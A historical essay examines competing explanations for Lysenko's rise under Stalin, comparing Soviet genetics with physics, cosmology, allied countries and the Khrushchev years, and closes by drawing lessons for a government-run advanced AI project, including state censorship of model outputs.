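Stalin's best-known public praise of Lysenko came in 1935, the year the Lenin Academy elected Lysenko a member. Lysenko was telling a congress of collective farmers about vernalization and the enemies who obstructed it when Stalin called out, in Kouprianov's version, "Bravo, comrade Lysenko, Bravo". Stalin was applauding a farming technique and an attack on saboteurs. Lysenko had only just begun to campaign for his own theory of heredity, so we can infer little from the applause about what Stalin thought of genes.

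The record for the next ten years is thin. Medvedev reports that the Politburo twice discussed the accusations against Nikolai Vavilov without reaching a decision, and that Stalin signed none of the papers for his arrest. Medvedev thinks the police arranged this to hide Stalin's part. That is plausible, but a missing signature is poor evidence of involvement. In July 1945 Stalin was not protecting Lysenko everywhere. He even did Lysenko some harm by choosing Sergei Vavilov, brother of the late Nikolai, from a list of 22 candidates for president of the Academy of Sciences. Medvedev believes Stalin wanted to look innocent of Nikolai's arrest, because foreign scientists had begun to ask about it.

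### The branching wheat

In 1946 drought struck farms that had not recovered from the war, and about two million people died in the famine that followed. On 30 December 1946 Stalin called Lysenko to the Kremlin and gave him some branching wheat seed that he himself had received as a gift from Georgia. The ears of this wheat divide into branches and carry far more grain than ordinary ears.

The large ears impressed Stalin, but farmers had known the plant since ancient Egypt and had good reasons for not growing more of it. According to Medvedev, it needs rich soil and wide spacing, and it puts too much of its growth into leaves. If farmers sow it as densely as ordinary wheat, the grain has little protein and the plants resist disease poorly. The flour has too little gluten for bread. Ears with three times the grain also don't increase the harvest if the field can carry only a third as many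 plants. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko knew earlier attempts to farm it had failed.

Stalin's gift of wheat reportedly weighed 200 grams, enough to sow about 20 square metres at the usual density. Lysenko got sacks of seed from Georgia as well and planted trial fields in the spring of 1947. Well before the harvest, he was praising the wheat in newspapers and mentioning Stalin's personal interest in it.

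On 27 October 1947, Lysenko reported the figures from a bad harvest to Stalin. At Odessa the wheat gave 500 kilograms per hectare, half the regional average, and in the Omsk region of Siberia frost destroyed the whole crop. At Lysenko's station near Moscow, yields ranged from 400 to 3,000 kilograms.

Medvedev says Lysenko also promised 10,000 kilograms per hectare for 1948 and 100,000 hectares under the new wheat by 1951. Borinskaya and her co-authors give the promised yield as 15,000 kilograms, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. The higher figure is about twenty times the normal harvest and five times the best result from Lysenko's own plots. Lysenko sowed a larger area in 1948, but the crop failed again, so this time the newspapers did not report on it.

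Historians who think the leaders sincerely trusted Lysenko often add that he deceived them with false reports. In this case, Lysenko reported the poor yields to Stalin, who supported him anyway.

### The letters of October 1947

Stalin answered four days later, on 31 October, and explained the failures himself. He said Odessa was too dry for a southern plant and Moscow had too little sun, so Lysenko should try Kiev or western Ukraine. Medvedev calls this sensible advice on where to grow a crop, though Stalin knew nothing about plant breeding. Stalin's reasoning also made it easy to learn nothing from the trials, because any failure could be blamed on the location. Soviet philosophy made practice the test of theory, but Stalin didn't treat a failed harvest as evidence against Lysenko's theory.

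Most of Lysenko's letter was about genetics. He asked for official measures against geneticists in research and teaching, and he told Stalin that capitalist countries had developed their science for eugenics and racism. Stalin replied on genetics in only a few lines. He wrote that Michurin's was the only scientific approach, that Weismann's followers denied the inheritance of acquired characters and did not deserve discussion, and that "the future belongs to Michurin".

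These letters help in judging whether the Cold War or Stalin's own belief lay behind the ban. Lysenko offered Stalin both arguments. In his reply, Stalin took up the inheritance of acquired characters and left out capitalism, eugenics and the West. He may have seen no need to repeat what both men took for granted, but if hostility to foreign science was his main concern, it is strange that he left it out.

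On 25 November Stalin sent copies of Lysenko's report on the wheat to every member of the Politburo, with a note that they would discuss it. He still did not ban genetics, and Lysenko's critics held their conferences in Moscow that winter as planned.

### Stalin takes over, May to July 1948

Stalin acted after Iurii Zhdanov, encouraged by the geneticists' campaign, lectured against Lysenko in April 1948. Lysenko complained to Stalin on 17 April, and at the end of May Stalin raised the matter at the Politburo. Medvedev quotes accounts by two men who were there.

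Dmitrii Shepilov, the Agitprop official who had approved the lecture, remembered Stalin saying that they must support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists". Shepilov wrote this in his memoirs and had an interest in appearing as Lysenko's brave opponent. The diary of Viacheslav Malyshev, a deputy head of the government, is a better source. On 31 May he recorded Stalin as saying that the party had no room for personal opinions, only for the party's. Stalin called Lysenko today's Michurin in farming technique. He added that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and as a man and needed supervision, but that anyone who tried to destroy him was helping "the Zhebraks".

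Zhdanov's father, Andrei, then planned a closed meeting of party officials and leading scientists. Shepilov and the philosopher Mark Mitin had a report ready by 7 July. Medvedev thinks this meeting would have strengthened Lysenko considerably. But Stalin wanted more, and decided that Lysenko should give his own report to scientists at the Lenin Academy. Medvedev thinks Stalin believed every science needed one leading authority, as Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic project, was in physics.

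Malenkov sent Lysenko's draft to Stalin's country house on 23 July. When Malenkov and Lysenko came to the Kremlin four days later, Stalin spent about an hour explaining his corrections. Five other leaders then joined them and discussed the coming session for another hour. Stalin told Lysenko to inform the scientists that the Central Committee had read and approved the report, which, Medvedev points out, was not true.

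### What Stalin cut and what he added

For years Lysenko kept the marked-up draft in his office to show to visitors, and after Stalin's death he sent the original to the party archive. Kirill Rossianov and Vladimir Esakov found it there in the early 1990s. Rossianov's 1993 article, "Editing Nature", used the corrections to study what had become of "class science", the idea that a scientific theory belongs to the social class that produced it. Stalin had gone through all 49 pages, and the main changes, as Medvedev describes them from this research, were these:

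| Lysenko's draft | Stalin's correction |
|---|---|
| A title about "Soviet" biological science | Crossed out "Soviet" |
| A section on the false basis of bourgeois biology | Crossed out the section |
| "Bourgeois world view" | "Idealistic world view" |
| "Bourgeois genetics" | "Reactionary genetics" |
| Criticism of Morgan and Wilhelm Johannsen, the Danish botanist who coined the word "gene" | Wrote "And Weismann?" in the margin |
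| Praise for the inheritance of acquired characters | Added that in the first quarter of the century the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than Weismann's followers, who had fallen into mysticism |

Lysenko had also written that all science has a class basis. Stalin wrote beside this, "Ha, ha, ha", and asked about mathematics and Darwin. Lysenko and his staff quickly added twelve paragraphs attacking Weismann after reading Stalin's note about him.

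Removing "bourgeois" changed the argument for banning genetics. If genetics was wrong because capitalists had produced it, much of Western science was suspect too, including the physics that had just given the Americans the atomic bomb. A Soviet official could also admit that genetics worked in the United States and still forbid it at home. Calling genetics simply false was a bolder claim, because the party was now claiming to know a fact about nature that held everywhere. It was also easier to refute, because a few good experiments could do it.

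Stalin left politics in the address, however. "Reactionary" and "idealistic" were terms of political abuse too. The published version, available in English in Lysenko's *Soviet Biology* (1950), still has a section headed "Two worlds—two ideologies in biology" and refers to a "new Soviet biology" and its reactionary opponents abroad. Its last pages also repeat Stalin's private letter almost word for word, including the sentence about the future belonging to Michurin. Lysenko presented this as the view of Soviet biologists.

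### Doctrine, belief or the Cold War

These corrections are hard to reconcile with the view that Stalin was imposing Marxist doctrine on science, because class science was the most Marxist idea in the draft and he laughed at it. Kojevnikov objects more broadly that it is hard to say which doctrine Stalin would have been enforcing. The party boasted of five ideological successes in scholarship, in philosophy (1947), biology (1948), linguistics and physiology (both 1950) and political economy (1951). Stalin took part in all five, openly or behind the scenes, yet the principles that speakers invoked often contradicted each other, and the linguists ended up with the theory their foreign colleagues accepted.

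Roll-Hansen takes the corrections as evidence that Stalin believed in Lysenko's biology. In a 2010 essay, he argues that Stalin thought it was valid for everyone and that scientists abroad would eventually accept it. Ethan Pollock, an American historian of the postwar scientific disputes, reaches a similar view from the archives. Rispoli quotes Pollock's 2006 book, which describes Stalin as "at times even desperate" to show that Soviet Marxism had a scientific basis. With that aim, Stalin needed the biology he approved to be true, because a mistake would count against Marxism itself.

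The letter and the edits make Stalin's belief hard to doubt, but Roll-Hansen's explanation for it, that he trusted the scientific establishment the regime had built, is weaker. Stalin had expressed Lamarckian views in 1906, before a Soviet establishment existed. He also had better advice than Roll-Hansen implies, and he ignored it. By 1948 much of the establishment was telling the party that Lysenko was wrong, in letters from biologists and in the Academy of Sciences' protest at his election to its ruling council.

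Krementsov attributes the decision to the Cold War and sees it as a choice of Soviet over foreign science. Much evidence supports him. From 1946 Andrei Zhdanov ran a campaign against "servility" to the West. Scientists lost access to most Western journals, and "courts of honour" tried researchers, including two biologists who had worked on a cancer treatment, for unpatriotic conduct. Stalin's remark about "the Zhebraks" also supports his view, since *Pravda* had denounced Anton Zhebrak in 1947 for what he wrote in an American journal. The session took place during the Berlin crisis.

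But Zhdanov, who led the campaign against the West, never admired Lysenko. Medvedev says Zhdanov saw genetics as a practical question and had noticed that Lysenko's promises had not been kept. Stalin toned down the attacks on Western science in Lysenko's draft. He had also given Lysenko the wheat in December 1946, some months before the government turned openly against its former allies.

Stalin's beliefs can explain which side he took but not why he acted in 1948, since he had held Lamarckian views for more than forty years and had let geneticists work for most of them. The famine may have contributed, probably by making him eager for a miracle wheat. Borinskaya and her colleagues suggest that the authorities needed people to blame for it, and speakers at the session did call genetics useless to farmers, but the government never publicly admitted that the famine had happened, which makes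 it an odd subject for a public trial. The Cold War had already made geneticists easy to attack for a year. The new event in the spring of 1948 was that a Central Committee official had criticized Lysenko in front of party propagandists, with Agitprop's approval but not Stalin's. Malyshev's diary suggests that this show of independence angered Stalin as much as the biology did.

Borinskaya and her co-authors write that in Stalin's last years officials told him of Lysenko's failures, and that he allegedly said Lysenko must learn to love criticism. In 1952 the main botany journal, *Botanicheskii zhurnal*, published attacks on Lysenko's theory of species with Stalin's permission. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock 2009) describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in this period and links it to a general shift in Soviet ideology from party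 loyalty towards scientific truthfulness.

Prezent lost his posts and his party membership in 1951. Pollock thinks this was more likely part of the campaign against "cosmopolitans" than part of the same change, since Prezent and many of the people he had promoted were Jewish.

Stalin let botanists criticize Lysenko, whom he had promoted. He had little reason to allow this if he merely wanted obedience, but he could easily allow it if he thought the biology was true and Lysenko was a flawed representative of it, which is how he had spoken in May 1948. The botanists were arguing about species, however, and Stalin never reopened the question of genes, so genetics remained banned.

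### A decision already taken

About 700 people attended the August session. They spent the second day visiting Lysenko's station at Lenin Hills, where his staff showed them the branching wheat. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Nearly all the other 48 praised Lysenko, including 15 of the Lenin Academy's 35 newly appointed full members.

The defenders of genetics did not know that Stalin had already approved Lysenko's address. They may have begun to suspect it on 4 August, when *Pravda* printed the address. Lysenko held back the news until his closing remarks. In the transcript, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), he says he was asked in a note about the Central Committee's attitude, and answers that it "has examined my report and approved it". The audience stood and applauded.

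On 7 August, the last day of the session, *Pravda* printed a letter from Iurii Zhdanov to Stalin dated 10 July, which the authorities had held for four weeks. In *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*, Zhdanov (1948) confessed to "a whole series" of mistakes. But he also wrote that he still disagreed with Lysenko about competition within species, and that Lysenko had produced no important new crop varieties and ran the Lenin Academy badly. *Pravda* would hardly have printed these criticisms without Stalin's consent. Stalin had given Lysenko's biology the party's protection without declaring Lysenko infallible.

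Petr Zhukovskii, who had mocked Lysenko's theories from the platform on 3 August, apologized at the end of the session. Later that month, in the Crimea, he told his student Medvedev that he had made his "Brest-Litovsk peace" with Lysenko, referring to the 1918 treaty in which Lenin gave up a large part of the country to survive. In a letter to *Pravda* that *Time* quoted, Zhebrak wrote that as a party member he could not hold views the Central Committee had found erroneous. Neither man claimed that anybody had convinced him. Only Iosif Rapoport refused to recant. The party expelled him, and he did not get back into science for ten years.

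### The dismissals

The Central Committee's secretariat began replacing people on 9 August, two days after the session closed. On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Michurinist biology and failed to educate students in its spirit.

At the Timiriazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, a Lysenko supporter replaced the director, Vasilii Nemchinov, who had spoken up for his staff at the session. Zhebrak and the breeder Petr Konstantinov lost their posts there, and Lysenko took over the department of genetics. Prezent became head of the biology faculty at Moscow University and took charge of Darwinism at Leningrad. Moscow University dismissed its entire departments of genetics and Darwinism. In the Siberian town of Tomsk, more than 50 people lost their positions. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant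 strains that geneticists had spent years collecting.

The biologist Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, estimated that several thousand people lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts, including the 127 teachers removed that autumn. Three scientists killed themselves: the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, the animal behaviour researcher Aleksandr Promptov and the mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii, whom officials had accused of fascism. Sergei Chetverikov, a founder of the genetics of wild populations, resigned from his university in Gorky. He said that if he gave up genetics, no geneticist would believe him.

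### What Stalin's support leaves unexplained

Without Stalin there would almost certainly have been no ban. The documents for 1948 are the strongest evidence in the record for any of the explanations, and they support Medvedev and Soyfer. But they cover only about twenty months, from the gift of wheat to the August session. The order to vernalize seed dates from 1931, four years before Stalin's "Bravo", and officials in Ukraine first gave Lysenko his laboratory. By 1947 he had been president of the Lenin Academy for nine years and director of the Institute of Genetics for seven. Medvedev says that Lysenko's dominance around 1940 was due only to Stalin's active support, including the arrests, but he offers no evidence from that period comparable to the letter of 1947 or the edits of 1948.

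Medvedev's idea that Lysenko supplied evidence for his leaders' beliefs also fits some of Lysenko's work better than the rest. Lysenko added the paragraphs on Weismann because Stalin asked about him, and he took on the wheat because Stalin gave it to him. But he had developed vernalization before Stalin noticed him, and he had been promising new varieties in record time since the early 1930s, before Stalin gave him the wheat.

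Stalin wasn't solely responsible for the scale of the dismissals either. He approved an address about biology, but Kaftanov ordered university heads to root out Mendelian genetics. The order's phrase about fighting Michurinist doctrine could be stretched to cover biologists who had only taught genetics, and Lysenko's followers had waited years for their jobs. Losses were smaller at the Academy of Sciences, where Sergei Vavilov controlled the process, which suggests that a good deal depended on who carried out the ruling.

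Stalin's Lamarckism does not explain why he picked Lysenko, who had a poor scientific reputation even among foreign biologists who believed in the inheritance of acquired characters. In December 1946 Stalin wanted someone to grow his wheat, and he sent for Lysenko as president of the Lenin Academy. Lysenko held that post because officials had made vernalization national policy before testing it, and because the police had shot Muralov, an earlier president.

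## Comparisons with physics, other countries and the Khrushchev years

Soviet physicists worked under the same ruler and official philosophy as the biologists. If Stalin's power and Marxist doctrine were enough to explain the ban on genetics, physics should have suffered something similar. Some physicists tried to bring that about in the winter of 1948–49.

### The physics conference of 1949

Marxist critics had at least as much to object to in relativity and quantum mechanics as in genetics. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probability of what a particle will do, and Niels Bohr argued that physicists cannot describe a particle apart from the way they measure it. Many Soviet philosophers called this idealism, the error of putting mind before matter. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin 1999) describes almost thirty years of such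 attacks. Critics also said the theories were too abstract and had lost touch with practice, a complaint Lysenko also made about genetics.

In November 1948 Kaftanov, the minister who had ordered the dismissals in biology, and Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, prepared a letter asking the party to allow a conference on idealism in physics. Kojevnikov, who found the draft in the archives, thinks it came from the ministry. Vavilov added a line that gave the academy a role in the meeting, which it had not had in Lysenko's August session.

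The Central Committee's secretariat approved the conference for 21–26 March 1949. The organizers met 41 times in three months. They booked a hall for 600 people, approved nearly every speech in advance and drafted a resolution that accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe, two leading academicians, of servility towards the West. They also told the physicist Iakov Frenkel to rewrite his speech and criticize his own mistakes. Most of the academicians they attacked were Jewish.

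Borinskaya and colleagues write that the planned physics conference was meant to condemn quantum physics and relativity. The committee's records suggest a more limited aim. No committee member called quantum mechanics itself idealist, and the resolution also asked for more research money and graduate students for the universities. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory. If he is right, physicists escaped only a purge of their leaders, whereas geneticists lost both their leaders and their theory, so the two cases are less alike than historians often assume.

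### Why physics escaped

The conference did not take place as scheduled. Physicists have usually attributed this to the atomic bomb. In an account that goes back to Igor Golovin, a deputy director of Kurchatov's institute, Beria suggested purging physics of quantum mechanics and relativity. Kurchatov answered that the bomb's design depended on both, and Beria took this to Stalin. Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the Bomb*, accepts the story and writes that the bomb saved "a small island of intellectual autonomy". Borinskaya et al. also credit the military value of nuclear research.

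On this explanation, Soviet leaders set ideology aside when scientists gave them something they badly wanted, and geneticists were defenceless because they had nothing as valuable to offer. This fits Joravsky's picture of officials who cared about results, and it counts against any account in which Marxist doctrine alone settled such questions.

Kojevnikov found no documents to support the story and gives several reasons to doubt it. Nobody in Soviet politics could openly argue that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kurchatov did not test a bomb until August 1949, so in March he had little standing to ask for favours. The surviving papers also show a more ordinary course of events. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed holding the conference on 10 May. Shepilov, the head of Agitprop, forwarded the proposal and wrote that the organizers had not prepared properly and should postpone, but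 he gave no new date. The secretariat agreed on 9 April, apparently without much discussion. Sergei Vavilov, who had not signed Kaftanov's new proposal, seems to have been in the room on other business. In October an official filed the matter as cancelled.

Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue, and his documents make one plausible. They do not rule out the bomb as an explanation, since a conversation between Kurchatov and Beria need not have left a record. His evidence also shows that the bomb gave some protection, because the organizers criticized nobody working on it. Vizgin argues more broadly, without relying on any one conversation, that physicists used the nuclear project as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s and so saved their science from the fate of biology.

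Relativity and quantum mechanics may also have been too well established to abolish, since physicists everywhere relied on them, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because biologists in most countries relied on genetics. The more important difference is that Lysenko had a replacement to offer. The physicists who led the attack in 1949 were mostly minor figures who found philosophical argument difficult, and they increasingly accused their rivals of kneeling to foreign science. Sympathetic officials could have given them posts, but they had no new physics for the state to adopt. If this is what saved physics, then Lysenko's own doctrine was necessary for his victory in biology.

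Soviet physicists were divided, although some people credit their unity for sparing physics a ban. Professors at Moscow University resented the academy's control of journals, money and honours, while academicians thought that the university sheltered poor science. In 1944 the university's physicists refused to elect Igor Tamm to the chair of theoretical physics that he had held before the war, and academicians got the minister to replace the dean. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, finds jealousy and wartime grievances behind the ideological dispute. At the planning sessions the university's side spoke at least three times as often as its opponents. Physicists competed for official backing much as biologists did, so such competition does not lead to a ban by itself.

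Comparing Soviet genetics with physics holds the leader, the ideology and the year nearly constant, but other things differed. Physicists were working on the atomic bomb and faced no rival doctrine. Stalin had held opinions about heredity since 1906 but had no comparable record on quantum theory. All these differences favoured physics, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

### Cosmology without a bomb

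Cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, helps separate them. It had no military use, and in the early 1950s cosmologists had not agreed on a theory in any country. It was also open to ideological attack. In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov said that Western theories of a finite universe with a beginning were religious tales. In December 1948 a conference in Leningrad ordered cosmologists to find a materialist explanation of the redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies that astronomers elsewhere took as evidence that space is expanding.

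Neither the bomb nor an established theory protected Soviet cosmology, yet Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, finds that it had no purge and no Lysenko. He writes that the party cared much less about cosmology than about genetics. Genetics was in more danger because, unlike cosmology, it bore on the harvest, which party leaders worried about every year.

Cosmology did suffer, however. Between 1934 and 1958 no Soviet scientist published a model of the whole universe like those Western cosmologists were debating. Soviet textbooks described the Western models as mathematics and avoided asking whether any of them was true. Kragh attributes the gap to political pressure and self-censorship. The Cold War campaign cannot be the whole cause, because the gap began thirteen years before Zhdanov's speech. Cosmology shows that official philosophy could drive scientists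 out of a field without a formal ban, police action or a favoured rival, as long as they could move to safer work in related areas.

### Four allies of the Soviet Union

After August 1948, Communist governments in Eastern Europe tried to follow Moscow's science policy, and nearly all required schools and universities to teach Michurinist biology. Some used Soviet textbooks, and others had local supporters write new ones. The pressure from Moscow began at about the same time across the region, but each country had different party leaders and scientists.

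Lysenkoism's reception outside the Soviet Union varied widely. In East Germany, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, Michurinist biology found almost no support. Georg Schneider, director of the Ernst Haeckel House, was nearly the only East German researcher who tried to demonstrate the inheritance of acquired characters, using axolotls, a kind of salamander. The Polish authorities introduced the doctrine by administrative order, but articles in its favour disappeared from the Polish press after 1956. In Romania it lasted until the mid-1960s, about as long as in the Soviet Union.

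Borinskaya and her co-authors say that Hungarians began to criticize Lysenkoism and undo its effects in 1953. Szabó's *The presence and perception of Lysenkoism and Michurinist biology* (2014), which uses the archives of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, describes a much more uneven history. After 1948 the Hungarian party purged textbooks, teaching and posts, yet the academy's Genetic Institute, under the geneticist Barna Győrffy, apparently resisted the new doctrine throughout. Szabó treats 1956 as a time of release and a 1958 debate on genetics as a restoration. In 1965–66 people at the academy still expected the switch from "Lysenkoist genetics" to be difficult.

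In January 1960 Lysenko spoke to a full house at the academy in Budapest. He had received more than two hundred questions in advance, and said he had prepared all night and was still trembling a little. Sándor Igali, a Hungarian scientist, recalled that the audience listened to the familiar phrases in "awkward embarrassment". Nobody had forced these scientists to believe Lysenko, but the academy still had to receive him with honour seven years after the supposed turn against his ideas.

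Szabó also found that Lysenko's Hungarian followers and the geneticists both believed that people should plan society and master nature, and that science should serve this work. Roll-Hansen thinks a similar attitude weakened Soviet scientists' defences. But the Hungarian geneticists kept their institute going, so the attitude did not have to lead to surrender.

The timing of Poland's break with Lysenkoism suggests that local politics mattered more than Soviet pressure or scientists' existing sympathies. Poland dropped the doctrine in 1956, the year it replaced its Stalinist leadership. Khrushchev was still supporting Lysenko in Moscow, and Poland remained a Soviet ally. The East German case also counts against existing sympathies as the deciding factor, since biologists there largely ignored Lysenko despite Germany's strong Lamarckian tradition.

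The comparison has weaknesses. East German scientists could leave through Berlin until 1961, so their government had a reason to treat them carefully that Romania's lacked. Moscow may also have pressed some governments harder than others. Most importantly, these countries received a finished doctrine after Lysenko had won, so comparing them can help explain what allowed it to take hold outside the Soviet Union, but not how it arose.

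### Belief without coercion in Japan

Although Japan had no Communist government and no order to teach Michurinist biology, Japanese specialists discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously in their journals until the mid-1950s, and a few authors went on publishing about them for more than twenty years after that. Among the reasons, Borinskaya and her co-authors mention postwar anti-American feeling and Japan's lack of advanced genetics. Left-wing scientists saw Michurinist biology as the latest science, and others hoped that it would help farmers. Few people in Japan knew exactly what had happened at the August session.

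The Japanese case is good evidence for part of the bottom-up explanation, because it shows that a trained scientist could take Lysenko seriously without fearing the police or hoping for a post from the party. Some of the Soviet scientists who praised him before 1936 may therefore have been just as sincere. The hope of better harvests also won him support in Japan, as it had in Ukraine.

Interest in Lysenko did not lead to a ban on genetics in Japan, where his supporters had no government willing to close laboratories for them. This is the strongest evidence for historians who, like Soyfer, see dictatorship as the main cause. In France, which also had a strong Lamarckian tradition, well-known biologists such as Jean Rostand and Jacques Monod criticized the August session, so that tradition did not guarantee Lysenko a sympathetic hearing.

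Japan is not a clean test of why Lysenko rose, because his Japanese admirers were partly drawn to him by his success in the Soviet Union. By the time most of them heard of him, he was the official voice of biology in a country that many left-wing scientists respected. Some of the appeal that looks spontaneous in Japan therefore came from Stalin's decisions.

### Lysenko without Stalin

After Stalin died in March 1953, the party still ruled, Marxism was still the official philosophy, and farms still produced too little. If Lysenko's position had rested only on Stalin's private belief in the inheritance of acquired characters, it should have collapsed soon afterwards. There were signs that it might. The party journal *Kommunist* called for free discussion in science, and the Central Committee let biological journals debate Lysenko's theory of species. Many researchers wrote letters against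 him, as did agricultural workers who knew how badly his methods performed. At Leningrad University, two defenders of genetics, Armen Takhtadzhian and Kirill Zavadskii, ran the biology faculty from 1953 to 1955 and brought back colleagues who had lost their posts in 1948.

Khrushchev kept Lysenko because Lysenko promised bigger harvests. That supports Joravsky's view that the leaders stayed loyal to Lysenko more because of their hopes for farming than because of biological doctrine. It also shows that Stalin's Lamarckism, which Medvedev emphasizes, cannot explain the last eleven years of Lysenko's career.

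In 1955 scientists made their largest protest, a letter asking the party's leaders to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Three biologists, Vladimir Aleksandrov, Daniil Lebedev and Iurii Olenov, wrote it and then collected signatures. Borinskaya and colleagues count more than 300 signatories, while a document collection that Vizgin cites gives 297. The difference may only reflect names added later. Landau signed, six years after the organizers of the physics conference had planned to denounce him. So did Tamm, who had lost his university chair, and Iulii Khariton and Iakov Zel'dovich, who had helped build the bomb.

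Physicists had little to gain for their own field by signing the letter against Lysenko. Many scientists had come to think that his monopoly damaged the country's reputation, defence and biology, and the discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 had made his denial of genes look absurd even to people outside biology. The physicists' importance to the state also made it harder for officials to treat the letter as disloyal. Khrushchev's relaxation of censorship and repression made the protest possible, so the change came partly from above.

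Lysenko lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy because of the letter. In 1956 and 1957 geneticists set up laboratories in physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences, and a new Institute of Cytology and Genetics opened in Novosibirsk. The physicists' prestige now protected geneticists, as it had earlier protected physicists. But it was still unsafe to criticize Lysenko, because Khrushchev shielded him even as monuments to Stalin came down. In 1961 the authorities in Stavropol demolished a 1952 statue of Lysenko with Stalin, who was holding a head of branching wheat.

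Lysenko's hold ended with Khrushchev's dismissal in October 1964. No new evidence about heredity appeared that month, and hundreds of scientists had signed a letter against him nine years earlier. For this phase the top-down explanation is clearly stronger, although the letter helps to explain why geneticists already had laboratories and a textbook when Lysenko fell.

The years after 1953 provide less evidence about how Lysenko rose, because Stalin left him with institutes, journals and loyal staff that he had not had in 1929. A new leader needed to do much less to keep him in place than to put him there.

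### Luk'ianenko's wheat

Pavel Luk'ianenko worked in the Soviet Union, in Lysenko's own field, while Lysenko controlled it, whereas the comparisons so far concern other sciences, countries or years. He was the breeder who told the 1948 session that his work rested on Michurinist biology.

Luk'ianenko came from a Cossack village in the Kuban, a major wheat region in the south, and from 1930 he bred wheat at a station in Krasnodar. In 1932 leaf rust, a fungal disease, destroyed at least a quarter of the region's winter wheat, by his estimate. Almost all of the 49 hybrids he was testing failed wholly or partly. He set out to breed a wheat that could resist rust, survive cold and stand upright under a heavy ear by crossing local varieties with foreign ones, many of them from the collection Nikolai Vavilov had built.

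In 1935 his wife and colleague, Polina Luk'ianenko, crossed an American wheat with an Argentine one that had inherited its short stem from Japanese varieties. During the German invasion the couple moved their hybrid seed to Alma-Ata. Their work produced a short, rust-resistant wheat called Bezostaya-4 in 1953, and the government approved it for farms two years later. An improved form, Bezostaya-1, yielded up to 6,000 kilograms per hectare on the best farms, about twice their previous harvests. By the late 1960s farmers were growing it on at least 13 million hectares in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, Turkey and Iran. Norman Borlaug, the American breeder who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his high-yielding wheats, was astonished by how well it performed far from home.

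The cross took eighteen years, including a war, to produce a finished variety. That was far longer than Lysenko had promised or the party had demanded.

He protected himself partly by what he wrote. His 1941 article on rust resistance in Lysenko's journal *Yarovizatsiia* used American research and his own data, and mentioned Lysenko only in the last paragraph. There he said he also used Lysenko's method of letting the wind pollinate wheat, then called for the greatest possible selectivity in fertilization, which is nearly the opposite. In 1948 he published another article in the same journal, with a title about changing the nature of winter and spring wheats by changing their conditions. Its text reports that most of these experiments failed or succeeded only in part, and most of its tables are about rust.

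Soviet officials could read such articles as loyal. Ivan Benediktov, who was minister of agriculture under both Stalin and Khrushchev, said in an interview published in 1989 that Luk'ianenko had been a devoted pupil of Lysenko. Soyfer also says he rose by serving Lysenko. But Luk'ianenko never studied with Lysenko, and colleagues recalled that he kept Vavilov's books in plain view in his office. His articles and his wheat support his colleagues' account. He may still have believed some of what he said about changing conditions, since in 1948 he was testing one of Lysenko's claims at some length.

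Control from above was therefore incomplete. The party decided what breeders had to say in public, who ran the main institutes and what students learned about heredity. It had much less control over which plants a breeder in Krasnodar, some 1,200 kilometres from Moscow, chose to cross. Even Vavilov's old institute went on collecting, and between 1946 and 1965 its roughly 130 expeditions brought back some 200,000 samples of seeds and plants.

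Luk'ianenko was not typical, however, and historians remember him because he succeeded. He never criticized Lysenko openly, and he was producing what the government wanted. A breeder could also call an ordinary cross Michurinist, because Michurin had crossed plants. A geneticist who studied chromosomes in fruit flies could not disguise the work this way, because the subject itself was forbidden. Nobody knows how many breeders tried what Luk'ianenko did and lost their posts, or how many students never learned enough genetics to try.

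## What each explanation implies for a state project to build advanced AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the American government to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any kind of mental work. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still build the most capable American systems, but calls for a state takeover continue. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction and wants to take it away from "oligarchs". Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

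*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a government-run project without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate too much power. The comparisons with Lysenko that follow are inferences from the history and do not come from these works.

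### If the sponsor dictates the answer

Medvedev and Soyfer argue that Lysenko won because a dictator favoured him and could make everyone else comply. The equivalent in an AI project would be a president who had already decided that the system was safe to use, and staff who learned to supply evidence that it was.

Governments already try to dictate what AI systems say. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes 2023 Chinese rules that require AI-generated text to fit "socialist core values". Developers reportedly have to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models, though the US Constitution would probably stop it from imposing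 censorship by law.

These rules concern what a model tells the public, and a government could impose them without holding any view about how AI works. They would come closer to Lysenkoism if a state project used its own models to check its research. The minister had to dismiss teachers and destroy textbooks to change what Soviet universities taught, whereas a developer can change a model's answers with almost no effort by rewriting the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. Ball and Hackemann point out that such changes are superficial, but removing material from the training data has a much deeper effect.

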